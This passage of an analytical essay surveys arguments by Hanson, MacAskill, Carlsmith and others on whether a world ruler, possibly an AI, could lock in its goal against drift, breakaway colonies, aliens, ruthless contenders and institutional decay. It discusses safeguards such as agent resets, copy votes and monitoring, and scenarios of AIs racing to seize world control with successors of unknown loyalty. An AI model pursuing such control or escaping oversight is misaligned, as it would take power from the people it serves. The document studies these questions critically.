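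Copying Stalin does not seem enough to remove rivals. If he wanted power for himself, each copy would want it for itself, like the selfish copies in Shulman's example. Despite sharing a temperament, the copies would have a strong motive to overthrow one another. Stalin would need to edit them so that they cared about his rule instead of their own.

Rulers could also design their successors. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences. A dictator would not need to watch a population designed to approve of the regime. People might also fix their own beliefs. For example, a religious zealot might make their faith immune to any future evidence.

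These measures interfere with different conditions for selection:

| Measure | Condition it weakens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Error correction and spare copies | Variation | Accidents rarely change the goal |
| Fixing one's own preferences | Variation | Experience no longer changes the goal |
| Designing successors | Variation | New minds start with their makers' goal |
| Resetting agents | Inheritance | Later agents do not receive what earlier ones picked up |
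| Checks by earlier versions | Unequal success | Agents that drift lose their posts |
| Votes among copies | Unequal success | One changed copy cannot decide anything alone |
| Monitoring weapons, rivals and travel | Unequal success | Other goals may exist but cannot gain power |

Copying agents exactly or designing their successors also makes inheritance more reliable. If agents with different goals are already present, more reliable inheritance helps selection, as it did with Ada and Ben.

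Suppose one agent in a thousand drifts each year, and drifted agents multiply 10 percent faster than the rest. Without safeguards, drifted agents become the majority within 50 years. If the ruler decides how many copies of each agent to run, so that drifting brings no advantage, only about 5 percent will have drifted by then. Agents still drift without selection, however, and about half will have drifted after 700 years. If the ruler also resets every agent once a year, the drifted share never rises above 0.1 percent.

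A ruler would not need all of these safeguards at the start. A government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After 27 such stages, the government would have lasted more than a billion years. If it had a 10 percent chance of falling at every stage, its chance of lasting that long would be only about 6 percent. If the risk started at 10 percent and halved at each stage, the chance would be about 81 percent. So the argument works only if each period is safer than the last as well as longer.

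### Colonies too far away to command

If a colony lies 50,000 light-years away, sending an order and receiving a reply takes 100,000 years. In that time the colony could arm itself and found many colonies of its own.

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson imagines a world government that already limits population growth, economic competition and value drift when travel to other stars becomes possible. He expects it to foresee the threat from an independent colony, which could drop all these limits and whose industries might then outcompete those at home. Tight control from the centre would be very difficult, and giving distant colonists an equal say would slow every decision enormously. A reader of the post adds that even a garrison 25 light-years away would wait generations for reinforcements, and asks why it would keep obeying. Hanson concludes that the government may ban colonisation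 beyond some manageable distance.

Under either policy, a single group that escapes and keeps expanding can undo all the earlier successes. Suppose each colony has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking away in any century. The chance that at least one does so in a given century is about 0.01 percent with 100 colonies and about 63 percent with a million. Over a million years, the chance with 100 colonies also reaches about 63 percent.

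Escape may not take many resources either. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output could send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to all other galaxies. If an hour's output is divided among a hundred billion launches, each uses about as much energy as humanity now uses in a week. That is a lot for a band of rebels today, but perhaps not in a much richer civilisation.

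In a comment on Carlsmith's talk, Greenblatt raises a worse possibility, vacuum decay. This is a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state, which would spread and destroy everything it reached. If technology could trigger it, even a tiny colony could ruin the ruler's plans, so the ruler would need to police every settlement.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that colonies could be safe without orders from home. The ruler could send its own colonists first, giving each group the same protected goal and the same procedure for settling disagreements when groups met. Each group could carry a saved copy of the original mind to check its agents locally. Once these colonists held all the reachable territory, rebels would have nowhere to expand.

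This plan relies on the safeguards working without help from the centre, because the ruler could not dismiss a colony that drifted. If safety mattered more than size, the ruler could settle just a few neighbouring systems, close enough to exchange messages within years. This would let the ruler survive the death of the Sun, but it would leave the rest of space open to others.

### Civilisations from elsewhere

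An agent that controlled the world might still have to compete with alien civilisations. In 2021, Hanson and three co-authors published a model of what he calls "grabby" aliens, which expand quickly, visibly change whatever they occupy and prevent other civilisations from arising there. Hanson explains the model in blog posts collected in *Our Future*.

The model is meant to explain why humans have appeared so early. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but most stars will last far longer. If advanced life requires *n* very unlikely steps, the chance that a planet has completed them by time *t* grows roughly in proportion to *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is about a million times as likely to produce advanced life. Most civilisations should therefore appear much later than ours, unless planets around long-lived stars are unsuitable for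 life.

Expansionist aliens would explain why we appeared so early compared with the lifetimes of stars. Once they fill the universe, planets without a civilisation can no longer produce one, so a civilisation like ours has to appear before then. Hanson estimates that expansionist civilisations appear about once per million galaxies, expand at roughly half the speed of light and already fill around half the universe. If our descendants expand too, they will meet one in about a billion years.

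We might not see such aliens because they would arrive soon after their light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that set out from a billion light-years away at half the speed of light would be visible here for a billion years before it arrived. At 90 percent of the speed of light, it would be visible for only about 110 million years. Hanson puts the chance of seeing none at roughly their speed divided by the speed of light, so if they travel at half the speed of light, we have about an even chance of seeing none.

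Control over Earth cannot prevent rivals that begin on other planets with their own resources. They may already be stronger than the world ruler when they meet it. Assadi notes that the problem of competition would come up again whenever civilisations from different planets met. A ruler that had banned colonisation to protect its goal would be especially weak, with a few star systems against an opponent that might hold millions of galaxies. Hanson suspects that governments would accept this risk because it is so distant, or would deny that it exists.

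Fear of aliens could also change a ruler's plans long before contact. In the post "An Alien War Nightmare", Hanson imagines a civilisation that taxes its interior heavily to arm its borders before it knows anything about its neighbours. This would make sense if moving weapons quickly took few resources and defenders had only a small advantage. An attacker advancing at 2 percent of the speed of light could cover 2 billion light-years in the 100 billion years before cosmic expansion cuts galaxy clusters off from one another.

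Two neighbours could also ally against a third, so Hanson expects civilisations to try to seem similar to potential allies. This situation is close to the story of the paperclip maximiser. The wish to attract allies might give a ruler that had kept its goal for a billion years a reason to change it.

The estimates are much less certain than their round numbers make them look, since they rely heavily on assuming that humanity arrived at a typical time. Carlsmith calls the reasoning "very fancy" and prefers the simpler explanation that life is extremely rare and the universe extremely large. Finnveden and colleagues expect any sighting of aliens to be billions of years away, even on assumptions that favour the existence of aliens. So aliens may limit how long world control can protect a goal, but they are unlikely to matter in the first few million years of that control.

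### Winning control in the first place

The ruler's safeguards preserve whatever goal it has when it installs them. Assadi warns that competition may change what agents value before anyone can stop it, in which case even a deliberately chosen future would reflect the earlier competition. The ruler would then not want to undo the change.

In a race to build successors, fear of a rival can lead an AI to build a successor that will probably not share its goal. If that successor won control of the world, the safeguards would probably protect a goal that the original AI did not have.

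The race can also favour ruthless competitors without changing anyone's goals. MacAskill argues that those likely to become global dictators are more prone than other people to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. He thinks they would also be more likely than average to do something terrible with their power, such as torturing enemies for fun.

Suppose 10 of the world's 100 most powerful leaders are ruthless. Half of these try to seize control, but only a tenth of the other 90 do, which leaves 5 ruthless contenders and 9 others. If each ruthless contender is three times as likely to win as each of the others, the chance of a ruthless winner is

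15 / (15 + 9) = 62.5 percent.

A short race would leave less time for goals to change. MacAskill thinks that once AIs speed up AI research, even a small lead could soon become decisive. The outcome would then depend mostly on who was ahead at the start, and the leader might be fairly decent. He suggests that if the United States won and built AI-run institutions on its liberal ideals, the people who wrote its constitution would have shaped the very long-term future. But a short race would leave less time to check whether a successor is loyal.

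A dictator might later give up power or think hard about what to do with it. MacAskill thinks careful reflection is less likely under a dictatorship, because a dictator never has to face critics. A treaty made before the race could avoid much of this problem, but each side would have to trust it when cheating was most advantageous.

### Would a world government decay?

A ruler that has escaped its rivals may still become worse at ruling. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), Hanson observes that some systems keep innovating, such as whole biospheres and industries with many different firms, while others become harder to change as they age. Programmers add features to software until every part depends on many others and changes become too difficult, and eventually they replace it. Legal systems also become tangled, although the Roman emperor Justinian had his simplified. Empires fall, older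 firms grow more slowly, and industries with only a few firms innovate less.

Hanson leaves open which kind of system a world government would resemble. One study he cites found that old firms grow more slowly than young ones but are no more likely to die in a given year. A 2023 study that he added later found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. But a decaying firm or kingdom usually has competitors ready to replace it, and a world government would have none. Caplan feared for this reason that it could stagnate and stay in power.

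Software also decays largely because its users and surroundings keep changing, so a government that had halted most change could avoid some of this decay. Finnveden and colleagues think a completely stagnant civilisation could remain stable for millions of years, though one that stagnated too early might not leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable.

If the decay breaks up the government, its successors will compete and the old pressures on the ruler's goal will return. If the government only stagnates, rivals still can't threaten that goal, but the ruler may do little to achieve it. For example, a paperclip maximiser with a very inefficient bureaucracy could be perfectly secure and make very few paperclips.

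Hanson asks whether keeping the system simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay. A reader suggests that a world government should handle planet-wide threats, guarantee human rights and leave almost everything else to smaller units, so that one unit can fail without bringing down the rest. This fits Bostrom's idea of a singleton that enforces only a few rules. This arrangement would let useful competition continue, but the ruler would still have to notice when a local experiment was becoming a rival.

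### Can anyone restrain competition, and should they?

Carlsmith is unsure that a ruler could suppress competition thoroughly enough, because selection acts at many levels at once. For example, a world government might end wars between states while its own departments still compete for staff and money, and the departments keenest to grow may gradually gain a larger share of both. The ruler would have to prevent this without preventing the learning and change it wanted. Carlsmith also doubts it is obvious that sufficiently advanced technology would let a ruler shape the world at will, as many futurists assume.

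Carlsmith also worries that if the attempt at central control succeeded, its supporters, who tend to imagine their favourite version of it, might get an incompetent or totalitarian one. Even a milder version could have the faults of guilds and monopolies, which keep newcomers out and stop experiments. Carlsmith compares the ruler to Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

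One member of Carlsmith's audience proposed allowing every kind of value except locust-like ones. Carlsmith replied that this would help if only a narrow range of values caused trouble, but that someone would first have to go through the other ways good values might be at a disadvantage. Even a narrow ban would require enough surveillance to find violators.

How much risk of tyranny is worth taking depends on how bad unrestrained competition would be. If Greenblatt is right that unrestrained locusts would destroy about 20 percent of the future's value, a world government that prevented the whole loss would still lower the future's expected value if it had more than a 20 percent chance of becoming a tyranny that left the future worthless. Someone who expects competition to destroy 90 percent of the value could accept a far greater risk. The acceptable risk is lower if a tyranny could be worse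 than nothing, as MacAskill's example of torture suggests.

### A safe goal is not necessarily a good one

A competent government can be more worrying than a decaying one. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson considers a world run by futarchy, a system he favours in which people choose measurable goals and use betting markets to pick the policies that seem most likely to achieve them. If the government's goal were to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might keep that goal safe by preventing any rival from arising, even as the population shrank comfortably to extinction.

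The subjects' approval would not show that the goal was good, since the ruler might have designed them to approve. MacAskill also worries about well-meaning people who design their descendants. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents who pass on their values perfectly could end it even without a dictator.

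Refusing to protect any goal has risks too, because someone with worse values might take over later. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could instead resist every source of change except those people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. For example, an AI might guard elections without caring who won them. But if voters could design the next generation of voters, the first majority could win every later election, and the AI would find no error in the vote count. An institution meant to keep the future open would therefore have to regulate the creation of new minds as well as elections.
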